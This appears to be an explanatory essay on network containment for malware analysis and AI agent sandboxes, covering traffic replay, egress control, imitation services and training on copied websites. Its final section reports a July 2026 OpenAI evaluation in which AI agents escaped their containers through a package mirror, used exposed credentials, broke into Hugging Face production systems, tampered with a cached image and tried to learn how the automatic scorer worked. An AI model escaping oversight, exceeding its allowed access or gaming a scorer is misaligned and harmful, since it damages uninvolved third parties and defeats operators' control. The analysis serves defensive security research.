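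Mozzie has to identify which parts of a message stay the same and which vary. Graziano and colleagues give the example of two recordings in which a random four-letter value happens to be "aabd" and "awed". Mozzie would treat the first "a" and the final "d" as fixed, and would fail to recognise the next value. If all 26 letters are equally likely, the chance that at least one position has the same letter in every recording is about 15% with two recordings and 0.6% with three. Accidental matches are more likely in real messages, which contain many fields, some of which vary only a little.

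The researchers tested ten samples. They counted a sample as fully contained when Mozzie could answer everything the sample sent in five consecutive runs. Successful containment took 14 recordings on average, ranging from 4 to 25. Even a simple name lookup took six recordings, because the reply has to repeat an identification number from the query and Mozzie had to learn this rule. The sample that needed four recordings made no name lookups.

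Mozzie failed on one sample, Koobface, where it reached only 72%. Koobface kept changing the names and IP addresses of its servers, so no two lookups in the recordings matched. Mozzie also can't replay encrypted traffic, because it runs on the network and has access only to the encrypted version. Graziano and colleagues suggest moving it inside the sandbox, where it could read messages before the sample encrypts them. Malware that chooses at random among many actions is also a problem, because each choice needs its own recordings.

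Replay also requires live access, because the recordings have to come from real servers. When a sample sends a message that isn't on the map, Mozzie connects to the real server, repeats the conversation so far to bring the server to the same point, and forwards the new message. It then uses the reply to improve the map for later runs. A new sample therefore communicates with real servers during its first runs.

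Fourteen runs per sample is far too many for a service that processes samples in bulk. That many runs is easier to justify for a malware family, since many "new" samples are repackaged copies of old ones, and Mozzie could use recordings of one variant to contain another. Recordings also preserve evidence, so an analyst can rerun a sample weeks after it arrived, when its controller has vanished, and see it behave as it did before. Replay gives the same replies every time, which live access can't do, and this removes one source of false alarms when analysts compare runs to detect evasion.

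### How much behaviour is lost

The largest measurement is in *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm* (2023), for which Deng, Shi and Mirkovic ran 2,994 malware samples downloaded in March 2017. They ran each sample on a physical machine for five minutes under full containment and five minutes under partial containment. Under full containment, no traffic left the laboratory. Under partial containment, name lookups and web traffic could reach the internet, while local services imitated file transfer, mail and the "ping" messages that test whether a machine is reachable. The system dropped all other traffic.

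Of the 2,994 samples, 1,737 used the network, and 1,354 of those (78%) opened more connections under partial containment. Without partial containment, analysts would have missed some connections from 45% of all the samples.

The result is weaker evidence of lost behaviour than it first appears, because it counts connections, and a sample that reaches its controller will naturally open a few more even if it does nothing else of interest. The study also didn't test INetSim or any of the other tools described above. Deng and colleagues judged that they could convincingly fake file transfer and mail, but not lookups and web replies, because malware uses lookups and web replies to fetch programs and commands. Apart from ping, which appeared in 47% of the samples that used the network, malware seldom used the services that are easy to imitate. File transfer appeared in 1% of those samples and mail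 in 4%, compared with 62% for lookups and 35% for unencrypted web traffic.

Live access also had limits. The samples looked up 5,548 different names, and 94% of these were missing from a public ranking of websites. The researchers checked 20 of the missing names by hand and found that none still led anywhere. A sample whose controller has gone gets no more response from the real internet than it would in a closed laboratory. Alrawi and colleagues recommend imitation services for this case.

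A better imitation can draw much more activity out of malware. In a smaller study, *Secure and transparent network traffic replay, redirect, and relay*, Lin, Shih and colleagues (2013) ran 12 samples for ten minutes each in a closed network, an open one and a mixed one. The mixed network sent traffic that looked like an attack to decoys, which were real machines running vulnerable software, and let the rest through to the internet. In the closed network, one worm that spreads by guessing passwords sent 707 packets (small units of network data) to its usual targets, all of them failed attempts to connect. In the mixed network it sent 369,199.

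That is more than 500 times as many, although most of the extra packets were presumably the same guessing repeated. The researchers also chose their 12 samples from 124 partly because those samples had communicated with a remote server, so the study favours malware that depends on a network. Still, the decoys supplied much of what the worm needed. In some cases the malware was more active on the mixed network than on the open one, perhaps because a decoy reliably accepts an attack that a stranger's computer might refuse.

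The decoys could not supply content that only the real server held. Another sample connected to a chat server on the internet and downloaded a further malicious program before it began scanning for victims. A decoy could have supplied that program only if the analysts already had a copy.

### WannaCry's unregistered address

An imitation network can also make malware stop by answering requests that would fail on the real internet. The best-known example is WannaCry, a ransomware worm that began spreading on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers. Before doing any damage, it sent a web request to a long, meaningless address that nobody had registered, and it quit if anything answered.

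Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address while analysing a sample and registered it that afternoon. He did this routinely, because owning an address that malware contacts lets a researcher count infected machines. It became clear only later that day that the registration had stopped the worm wherever it could reach the address. Hutchins confirmed this by running the sample twice. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but encrypted the test machine's files when he blocked the address on that machine.

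Hutchins explained the request as a clumsy sandbox check, and many analysts agreed. An unregistered name doesn't resolve on the real internet, but in a laboratory where INetSim answers every lookup with its own address, it leads to a working web server. A reply would therefore indicate an imitation network. Necurs, an earlier malware family, had made a similar check by looking up several random names and quitting if they all resolved to the same address.

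WannaCry's domain check has several possible explanations. Necurs generated new domain names each time, so nobody could register them in advance, but WannaCry used one fixed name, which let an outsider disable it by registering that name. WannaCry's developers may have copied the idea badly. They may instead have wanted a way to stop a worm that could easily get out of control, though anyone who read the code could have used it too. Or the check may have been left over from testing, when it would have kept the worm from running on the developers' own network. The code is consistent with all three explanations, and the developers have never explained the check.

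Whatever they intended, a network that answered every request would have hidden the ransomware from an analyst, whereas a laboratory with no network would have revealed it. Answering only for names that exist would fix this, but the analyst can't know which names exist without consulting the real DNS. Deng and colleagues let lookups out to the internet, which avoids the false answer but lets whoever runs the relevant name server see that a machine has asked about the name.

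### Copied websites for agents

Developers of AI agents build imitation networks for much the same reasons as malware analysts. They want the agent to get realistic, repeatable replies without affecting real websites. They have an advantage over analysts because they usually choose the task and so know which sites the agent will need.

WebArena, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues released in 2023, gives an agent working copies of several kinds of site on the operator's own servers, including a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing platform and a content management system. The sites run real open-source software filled with realistic data, so clicking a button changes a database as it would on a public site. The benchmark has 812 tasks. A scoring program can check the site's final state, for example to see whether the agent placed the right order, and the operator can then restore the site for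 the next run.

Tasks on the copied sites can be hard for agents. In the original paper, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent scored 58% on the same benchmark and 87% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so these scores don't mean that copies are harder than real sites, but they do show that a benchmark on live sites isn't necessarily more demanding.

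General-purpose shop software differs from the shops that an agent will eventually use. *REAL* (2025) tries to reduce this difference with replicas of 11 well-known websites for shopping, travel and similar purposes. The best model at the time completed 41% of its 112 tasks, which include bookings and purchases. The replicas behave identically on every visit, which makes scores comparable but removes the changing layouts, slow pages and checks for automated visitors that cause problems for agents on the web.

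When an agent buys something from an imitation service, no seller takes payment, runs out of stock or complains. This is a benefit for most training, because the agent can buy the wrong thing a thousand times without harming anyone. But the agent never learns from what happens after it places an order. Imitation services are also slow to build.

### Fixed document collections

Search agents need fewer imitation services because answering questions only requires reading. The operator can replace the web with a stored collection of documents and a local search engine.

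*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adapts a test that OpenAI designed for the live web, with questions whose answers are short but very hard to find. It uses 830 of these questions and replaces the web with a collection of about 100,000 documents. People checked that the collection contains the evidence for each answer, and the designers added misleading documents that resemble that evidence. The agent can search the collection and receive the best matches, but it can't reach anything else.

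Because the collection never changes, researchers can vary one part of the system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional keyword search engine. With a newer engine that compares meanings, it answered 70.1% and made fewer searches. On the live web, a difference like that could come from changes to the pages between the two tests or to a commercial search engine's ranking.

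A fixed collection also prevents agents from cheating by finding a benchmark's answers through live search. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), from Scale AI, reports that search agents tested on three popular benchmarks came across the benchmark itself online, answers included, for about 3% of the questions.

For training, the best evidence is still the comparison in *ProMMSearchAgent*, where using a local collection reduced the agent's accuracy very little. An agent can evidently learn how to search without searching the web. It can't learn today's news that way, and it gets little practice at recognising that a page is out of date. *BrowseComp-Plus* also guarantees that its collection contains the evidence, whereas on the web an agent has to decide when to stop looking for something that may not exist.

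### Search engines and tools simulated by a language model

A language model can also imitate internet services. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), the agent's queries go to a second model, which writes documents that look like search results. *ZeroSearch* first trains this second model to write either useful or useless documents on request, then increases the share of useless ones as the agent improves, so that the agent has to learn to cope with poor results.

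An agent trained with a simulated search engine of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did about as well as one trained with a real search engine, and an agent trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did slightly better. The researchers put the cost of roughly 64,000 queries at $71 for the larger simulator and $587 for Google.

The simulator outperformed the real service, but that result deserves some suspicion because the researchers gave the simulator each question and its correct answer. It could therefore write useful documents about facts it had never learned. This works for training on questions with known answers. Without the answer, the simulator can draw only on its own training, and it may invent the rest. INetSim's stock page is obviously a placeholder, whereas an invented document can look exactly like a real one. An agent that earns reward by trusting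 such documents may learn to trust documents too much.

The same approach works for tools that would be dangerous to use for real. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, had a language model imitate tools such as bank accounts and email, and watched for harmful mistakes by the agent using them. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way could have happened with the real tools, so nearly a third were probably products of the simulation. That rate of false alarms is tolerable in a search for dangerous behaviour, since somebody can check them afterwards. The figure doesn't show how many real failures the simulation missed.

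Agents can also train on simulated experience first and real experience later. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) trained agents on replies from a model of the environment. In settings where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but resource-intensive, the agents matched its results without using the real environment. Further training in the real environment improved them again, with far fewer real interactions than training there from scratch.

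### Which tasks a copy can serve

A copy of an internet service works when the operator can store everything the task depends on. Examples include editing a website, fixing a program, answering a question about settled facts, and installing common software, for which AI developers already keep package mirrors. In malware analysis, copies work for re-running a sample against its recorded network traffic and for watching a worm attack decoys. In all these cases a copy is safer than live access, and it is often better because the operator can reset it and repeat the run.

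The operator can refresh a collection of copied pages every night, which is good enough for many questions but not for whether a flight still has seats. If the task requires someone outside to act, such as by accepting a payment or confirming an appointment, a copy lets the agent practice only its own side of the exchange. Malware analysts face the same limit when a control server holds a program they have never seen, because their imitation of the server cannot supply it.

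Realism matters somewhat less for agents than for malware. An agent can still learn to use an online shop after recognising it as a copy, whereas a malware sample that recognises INetSim's default page may quit and waste the run. The risk is that the agent behaves more or less carefully than it would with real customers, or comes to assume that every website is a copy.

The published results suggest that agents could do far more of their training on copies of internet services than supporters of live access assume, especially for search. Live access is easiest to defend for a final stage of training or a test of the finished agent, when the agent might make a few thousand real requests instead of millions.

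## Controlling outgoing traffic in malware experiments

Some malware reveals its purpose only after it reaches its real controller, so analysts who want to observe it have to let some traffic out. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe the dilemma in *GQ*. A sample with unrestricted internet access may send spam, help flood a website until it fails, click on advertisements to defraud the advertisers, or relay other attackers' connections, but a sample with no access will almost certainly fail to work as intended. Analysts therefore use egress control, a set of rules for allowing, altering, redirecting or dropping outgoing traffic.

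The rules have to run outside the sandbox. Kreibich and colleagues assume that a sample can take over everything inside its virtual machine, including the operating system, so a firewall installed there would offer no protection. They also assume that the sample can't break out of the virtual machine, which leaves the network as its only way to reach other machines.

### Potemkin and the spread of worms

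The first large systems for running malware were honeyfarms, which researchers built to catch worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. A honeyfarm is a collection of honeypots, decoy computers that researchers leave open to attack. *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* (Vrable, Ma and colleagues, 2005) describes one that imitated over 64,000 computers with a handful of servers.

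Potemkin's only physical link to the internet ran through a single gateway. When a packet arrived for one of Potemkin's addresses, the gateway passed it to a server, which created a virtual machine to act as the computer at that address. Everything the virtual machine sent out went back through the same gateway.

Blocking all of that outgoing traffic would have defeated the purpose, since an attacker can't open a connection to a computer that never replies. A looser rule lets a honeypot answer only machines that contacted it first. This makes infection possible, but it still blocks name lookups and prevents malware from contacting its controller. Potemkin could hand the lookups to a local name server. For other traffic that couldn't safely leave, Vrable and colleagues used reflection, in which the gateway sent the traffic back into the farm and another virtual machine took on the intended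 victim's address. This let the researchers watch a worm spread from one honeypot to another.

Reflection also created a risk that a honeypot would infect an outside computer with a second worm. Suppose two computers on the internet, X and Y, infect two honeypots with different worms. Reflection lets each worm spread to the other honeypot. The honeypot that X attacked is still allowed to reply to X, so it can now send Y's worm to X. Vrable and colleagues point out that researchers have no right to infect a computer again just because it is already infected.

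Vrable and colleagues gave each infection its own isolated copy of the internet's addresses, which they called a universe. Traffic could be reflected only within the universe it came from. This isolation also has a drawback, because some worms depend on others. Nimda, for example, used a back door left by an earlier worm, Code Red II. The researchers found no ideal answer and let the operator decide which infections could mix.

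In a trial with one gateway and nine other servers, Potemkin created over 2,100 virtual machines in ten minutes. Vrable and colleagues were still dealing with crashes, overloads and hangs, and they describe the system as far from ready for production. The honeypots ran Linux, and the paper mentions no successful infection during the trial, so it was a good test of how many computers the farm could imitate but hardly tested containment.

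### Botlab and the need for human approval

A few years later, researchers had turned from worms to botnets, networks of infected computers that take orders from a controller. By some estimates, botnets sent about 85% of all spam. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* (John, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2009) describes how the University of Washington ran captive bots to record the spam they sent. Out of thousands of malicious programs, the researchers found only seven distinct spamming bots.

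Botlab filtered traffic between the captive machines and the internet. It dropped connections to ports associated with known weaknesses, limited the rate and amount of traffic, restricted how long a new sample could run, and diverted outgoing mail to an imitation mail server. A person had to approve any other kind of traffic before it could leave. John and colleagues had hoped to automate the whole process, but soon decided that full automation could not be safe, because someone had to judge whether unfamiliar traffic was harmless.

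Some bots needed special handling. MegaD began by sending a test message to a mail server run by its operators. That server returned an ID number, and the controller gave no further orders until it had confirmed that the message with that number had arrived. An imitation mail server couldn't supply a valid number, so the researchers let mail for that one server through and kept diverting the rest. A variant of the Rustock bot sent its spam through Hotmail's website, so the researchers had to build a false Hotmail to catch it, which worked only because the bot didn't check the site's certificate.

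John and colleagues were confident that they had harmed nobody, but they stopped running new samples anyway. More and more botnets encrypted their messages, so the researchers could not tell what an outgoing packet would do. Bots also updated themselves, so a traffic pattern approved as harmless could later become harmful. The researchers let each remaining bot contact only one known controller and planned to cut the bot off once that controller moved. They dropped Storm, which communicated with many other infected computers.

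The safeguards also limited the research. Some samples probably never became active because Botlab blocked something they needed, so John and colleagues may have underestimated how many kinds of spamming bots there were.

### A decision for each connection

*GQ* (Cui, Paxson and Weaver, 2006) describes a honeyfarm that watched a quarter of a million internet addresses for worms. According to Kreibich and colleagues, the gateway in that first version had nine containment steps built in, in a fixed order, and the researchers had to take the system offline to change them. As they moved from worms to other malware, they needed different rules for different samples.

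The later GQ therefore split the work between two machines. A gateway stands between the captive computers and the internet, and a separate containment server holds the rules. When a sample opens a connection, the gateway first directs it to the containment server, which returns a decision for the gateway to enforce. The server can have the gateway forward the connection unchanged, limit its rate, drop it, or redirect it to another destination or a local imitation service. The server can also rewrite messages in either direction, but it must then handle everything the two sides exchange. The gateway enforces the other decisions alone once the connection is open.

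Suppose that a sample fetches instructions from its controller over the web, sends spam, and scans strangers' computers for weaknesses. An analyst could treat the three activities like this:

| What the sample does | Decision | What the analyst learns | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches instructions | Forward requests that match the known pattern, drop the rest | The controller's current orders | New kinds of request, and any backup controller |
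| Sends mail | Redirect to a local mail server | The text of the spam and the list of recipients | How real mail servers respond, and any orders that depend on real delivery |
| Scans strangers | Drop, or redirect to decoys | The addresses it tries and, with decoys, the attack that follows | How the real computers would have responded |

Rate limits suit traffic that is harmful only in bulk, so they would be a poor choice for the spam in this example. John and colleagues saw some bots send more than 1,500 messages a minute, and a limit of one a minute would still send strangers 1,440 unwanted messages a day. Rewriting is useful when a single connection carries both data the analyst wants and data that could do damage. If the controller's reply contained an order to attack a particular company, the containment server could remove that order and pass on the rest, if someone had already worked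 out the reply's format.

A malware experiment may work even if very little traffic reaches the internet. One of GQ's activity reports covers a machine infected with the spam bot Grum. GQ forwarded 682 connections to the bot's controller and sent 144,997 mail connections to a local server, so fewer than one connection in 200 reached the internet. That was enough for the bot to keep receiving orders and sending spam to the local server.

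GQ was much smaller than Potemkin, running five or six experiments at a time with up to about a dozen machines each. Kreibich and colleagues argue that by 2011 researchers gained more from separate, carefully controlled experiments than from thousands of honeypots. They didn't need live access for some questions. For example, they sorted about 10,000 samples into families by sending all the traffic to a local server and examining what each sample first tried to contact.

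### Starting from denial

Kreibich and colleagues first run a new sample with all outside contact blocked. A local server accepts whatever the sample sends but gives no meaningful reply. The analyst works out which connection attempts look like requests for instructions and which look like attacks, then opens the narrowest possible path for the requests. Allowing all web traffic would be too broad, since malware can use the web both to get instructions and to attack websites. The analyst might instead allow only requests for pages whose addresses follow a certain pattern. The analyst then reruns the sample, checks what is still blocked, and repeats the process until only the connection to the controller is open.

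This takes longer than blocking a list of known dangers, but it also protects outsiders against unlisted ones. In 2008 Kreibich and colleagues studied the Storm botnet using captive machines that relayed messages between its controllers and its other members. Articles at the time often stated that Storm's relays did nothing malicious themselves. In June the local server began receiving unexpected file-transfer connections. Someone upstream was trying to use the relays to log in to other people's websites with known passwords and insert malicious code into their pages. A rule based on the published descriptions would have let those attacks through.

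Even a narrow exception can go wrong. In June 2009 the researchers were running Waledac, a spamming bot that stopped working when their imitation mail server didn't greet it as Google's would. They let it send one test message to a real Gmail server. Their addresses then appeared on a public blacklist, although nothing else had left the system. Waledac identified itself to mail servers with a distinctive word, which Google had recognised and reported. The researchers stopped allowing such test messages.

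Botlab had made a similar exception for MegaD, but MegaD's messages went to the botnet's own server, while Waledac's went to a company outside the experiment. An analyst therefore has to consider who will receive the permitted traffic as well as what it contains.

Rules written for one malware family may not fit the next sample given the same name. In February 2010, Kreibich and colleagues found a program that sometimes behaved like MegaD and sometimes like Grum. Denying traffic by default kept the mismatch from harming anyone, but such cases make it risky to choose ready-made permissions from a library.

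The method's greatest weakness is that it depends on careful manual work. Kreibich and colleagues concede that writing a policy can take a long time, and GQ had no tool for proving that a finished policy did what its author intended. Instead, they checked GQ's activity reports and watched for their own addresses on blacklists. Their addresses were rarely listed, which is encouraging, but a blacklist shows only the harm that someone has noticed and traced to the right address.

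### How often researchers described their containment

Few research groups documented their precautions thoroughly. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 36 papers, published between 2006 and 2011, that relied on running malware. It checked each paper against 25 criteria for correct data, transparent methods, realistic conditions and safety. The only safety criterion was whether the researchers had used containment to reduce attacks on others.

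That criterion applied to 28 of the papers. Six met it, two explicitly described experiments without containment, and the other 20 were unclear. Papers from the leading conferences did only slightly better, with three of 11 meeting it. Some laboratories may have taken precautions that their papers don't mention, and the reviewers acknowledge that authors may have run out of space. But the reviewers also searched related papers and technical reports for the missing details and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. In about three-quarters of the 36 papers, researchers had given malware access to the internet.

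Rossow and colleagues recommend that researchers at least redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and detect and suppress floods of traffic. Researchers should describe these rules, explain how they may have affected the results, and ideally report any breaches.

In their own experiments, Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 samples, usually for at least an hour each. They redirected spam and infection attempts to local honeypots, limited bandwidth and the number of simultaneous connections, and used an intrusion detection system to monitor for breaches. But they allowed ordinary web traffic, name lookups and chat so that samples could reach their controllers. These rules were looser than GQ's, even though Kreibich and Paxson worked on both papers. Nobody can write a policy by hand for each of 10,000 samples, so researchers running an experiment of that size have to accept either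 more risk or less realistic behaviour.

These guidelines are still in use. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, includes them in its checklist *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research* and admits there that it has made several of the listed mistakes itself. Alrawi and colleagues add that the threats have changed since 2012. Ransomware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency have appeared, and malware now also runs on cloud servers and household devices. Rules written to detect spam and worms won't necessarily recognise what these programs do. They advise researchers to define an experiment's scope and threat model (what the malware might do and to whom) before choosing a sandbox. They also ask for full documentation, since most of the papers they read still lacked important details about the sandbox.

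### What live traffic gives away

A malware sample with live network access can send out information about the sandbox as easily as it can receive commands. Five years before SandPrint, Yoshioka, Hosobuchi and colleagues (*Your Sandbox is Blinded*, 2011) submitted similar reporting programs to public analysis services to learn their internet addresses. They tested 15 services, chosen from 33, and used the addresses to hide a sample's behaviour from all 15. About three months after their first tests, someone reported that attackers had used the method on several public services.

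An attacker could learn about a sandbox even if it had no internet connection. In *On the Power of Decoy Injection*, Kasama, Orii and colleagues examined 16 kinds of information about a sandbox, including Windows product keys and installation dates, and found that many could identify it. Some of this information appeared in the reports that sandbox services sent back to whoever had submitted the program. Operators therefore need to check their reports as well as their traffic.

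Much of the leakage may happen without any attempt to expose the analyst. In experiments by Rossow and colleagues, 34.7% of the active malware families sent out at least one identifying detail in readable form, such as the sandbox's address or Windows user name. Bots commonly send their controllers such details about the computers they infect. An analyst who forwards the control traffic also forwards these details, unless a rule replaces them.

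Egress control can also reveal the sandbox. Vrable and colleagues warned that an attacker could test for a honeypot by checking whether its attempts to infect other machines succeeded. A subtler sign comes from spam bots, some of which report their delivery rate to their controllers. An imitation mail server that accepts every message makes that rate implausibly high. John and colleagues found that failed name lookups caused enough errors to make the rate look natural, while GQ's mail server could drop some connections at random.

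Some bots inspected the mail server's greeting, so GQ's imitation server began copying the greeting from the real server the first time a bot tried to reach it. This required a brief connection to a stranger's computer, but the spam stayed inside GQ. Kreibich and colleagues expected an arms race in which malware tests the imitation more closely and analysts have to keep improving it.

### Harm to third parties

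The people a malware sample attacks have not agreed to take part in the experiment. Kreibich and colleagues note that they may have to clean up infections, filter spam and fend off attacks, and that they sometimes lose money. A researcher who knowingly allows this is partly responsible for it, even if the malware would have attacked somebody anyway. Some earlier researchers had treated the matter lightly. The developers of CWSandbox, an early analysis system, simply acknowledged that using it might harm other machines on the network.

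The law was less clear. Vrable and colleagues knew of no precise precedent in 2005, but thought researchers could be liable for the damage if they foresaw the danger and failed to act after detecting an infection. Researchers also had a practical reason for caution. Complaints and blacklisting can end an experiment or distort its results, since malware may behave differently once other networks start refusing its connections.

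Two research groups disagree about whether malware experiments can be safe. John and colleagues concluded that only blocking all traffic is provably safe, and suspected that a determined opponent could make safe and effective botnet research impossible. Kreibich and colleagues replied that malware authors may be able to spoil an experiment, but that tight containment can still prevent harm. If a sample does not work without dangerous traffic, the analyst can abandon it.

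That reply is convincing for attacks that leave the sandbox directly, but less so for control traffic. John and colleagues note that even a harmless-looking control message could cause other infected computers to do damage. The Storm experiment shows how this might happen. GQ blocked attacks by the captive relays but let the relays pass on the botnet's orders. Storm presumably had many other relays and would have worked without these, so the added harm may have been tiny. Still, that harm can't be measured by checking for attacks from the researchers' own machines.

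### Traffic that no rule can sort

Kreibich and colleagues expected safe containment to remain possible until attack and control traffic became so mixed that nobody could tell them apart. In 2011, most of the malware they saw still had control traffic that was easy to recognise.

They also describe how a spammer could create such a mixture. The spammer could scatter a few private addresses among millions of real ones and keep a bot working only if messages to the private addresses arrived. To keep the bot working, an analyst would have to let the spam out, because they couldn't tell which addresses were the spammer's and allow only those. The researchers could manage MegaD's test only because its messages went to a server they could identify.

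John and colleagues imagined an even harder case, a botnet whose control messages are also attacks. An infected computer would treat such a message as a command, while any other computer that received it might be compromised. The analyst couldn't tell in advance which computers belonged to the botnet, and so couldn't tell whether a given message would do harm.

Neither design was known to be in use, but a milder version of the problem already existed in ordinary web traffic. Rustock sent spam through normal visits to Hotmail, and the researchers could intercept it only because they knew what the bot was doing there and could impersonate the site. Interception is harder when traffic is encrypted or when a task involves visiting many unfamiliar websites, as the tasks of AI agents with live access often do. A bot could even do harm using only normal page requests. If thousands of infected computers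 sent them to the same site at once, the site might fail, but a gateway monitoring one of those computers would detect no connection worth blocking.

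## Network boundaries around AI agents and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

A malware gateway handles traffic from a few programs that an analyst is studying closely. An AI developer needs the same kind of boundary around thousands of runs at once, most of which have a legitimate reason to use the network. Developers usually compromise by giving agents access to a few internal services and blocking everything else, but at OpenAI in July 2026, one of those services provided a route out of the boundary.

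### What an agent's sandbox connects to

OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container and set the network rules separately. According to OpenAI, the rules varied with the dataset or task. Some runs were meant to have no internet access and no tools, while others could install packages or browse.

Containers installed packages through the internal mirror, which ran JFrog's Artifactory software. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described this software as a proxy and cache for package registries, meaning that it fetched packages from outside and kept copies. This reduced direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable, because runs didn't fail every time a public registry was slow.

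OpenAI's web cache, WebCache, gave agents live network access because it could forward requests that changed things online, as well as return saved pages. On 26 May, agents found access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used the tokens through WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July incident.

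Operators can also list the outside destinations that a sandbox may reach. *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does this on Hawk, its evaluation platform. By default, a Hawk sandbox can't reach anything outside, and the researcher has to name each permitted host exactly. On the strict setting, a proxy outside the sandbox normally lets through only the types of web request meant for reading. An agent can download a package from a permitted host but can't upload one in the ordinary way.

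METR acknowledges that a request to read a page can carry data out in the page's address, and that the proxy can't control what the host does when it receives the request. It also says that some of Hawk's virtual machines use a different proxy, through which an agent could upload data to a permitted package index.

The last connection is to the model. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the same arrangement as Amazon's, with the controlling program outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore needs no connection to the model and holds no key for using it.

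Other agent programs run entirely inside the sandbox and must call the model from there. In April 2026 AISI ran one of these, OpenClaw, with all outside access blocked except for internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Malware analysts had the same trouble with identifying details inside the sandbox. Closing the network makes those details harder to send out but doesn't remove them.

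### The July incident

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was an internal research model of similar size, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and it took most of the actions in the incident. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products. It also ran them without the system prompts and automatic review that its products use.

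Agents had already used a flaw in the package mirror to reach the internet on 26 May, and on 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over it. After the mirror broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. Engineers removed a credential that many runs had shared and blocked the routes they knew to be vulnerable. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents were again reaching the internet through it, using a different, unknown flaw.

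The clearest example of what went wrong came on 9 July, when an agent broke out of its container, took control of the virtual machine around it and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outgoing traffic rules correctly blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package mirror.

Once outside, agents collected credentials left exposed online. They also took over a publicly reachable sandbox set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered Hugging Face's production systems through the part that processes user-uploaded datasets. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process these datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained administrator-level access to one connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.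 By late July, OpenAI had also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company couldn't identify the model. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. On 20 July, OpenAI, which had missed earlier warnings, connected the intrusion to its own evaluation, and it said so publicly the next day.

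Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face worked partly from logs it recovered from the Modal sandbox, and OpenAI had its own records, so their agreement on the main events is some evidence that the account is accurate. That evidence is weaker because OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's review.

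Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining over a thousand transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package mirror and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI both believed they were trying to steal the test solutions. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. They already had a way to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but thought the scorer might detect this. If this is right, keeping the benchmark's answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for going online.

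That investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their report is good evidence about what the agents in the incident did and why, but OpenAI is still the main source on how the network boundary failed.

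### What "no internet" left out

On 28 July OpenAI stated that the evaluation had not given the models direct internet access. That was true of the container, but the container could reach the package mirror, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages. Once an agent could make the mirror fetch something other than a package, it had an indirect path, meaning a route to the internet through a permitted service that is itself connected.

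One way to make this precise is to draw each system as a point, with an arrow from A to B whenever A can send B a request. "No internet" then means that no arrow runs directly from the container to the internet. Containment also requires that no chain of arrows leads there through systems an agent could misuse. OpenAI's chain had only two arrows, from the container to the mirror and from the mirror to the internet, and its engineers had created both on purpose.

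The mirror's own code, which was supposed to do nothing but fetch packages, kept the two apart. That made a commercial package manager, Artifactory, part of the security boundary. It was poorly suited to this role. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents with only the permissions needed to install software could leave messages for each other there.

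In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models had moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report describes a shorter route, in which agents sent requests out through the mirror itself. It treats their attacks on the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure as a separate matter that didn't contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent therefore didn't need to compromise the rest of OpenAI's network to reach the internet.

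Those separate attacks show two further problems with the drawing. The first is that a mirror also connects sandboxes to each other. One agent replaced a trusted software image in the mirror's cache with its own, so any run that requested the original could have received and executed the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any run did. A mirror could spread an attack between runs in this way even if it had no outside connection.

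A program inside the boundary can also change the connections that a network diagram shows. On 19 July, agents powered by another unreleased model regained administrator rights over the mirror, then obtained credentials for managing OpenAI's cloud systems. They used the credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. With these new connections, a diagram that was accurate in the morning would have been wrong by the evening.

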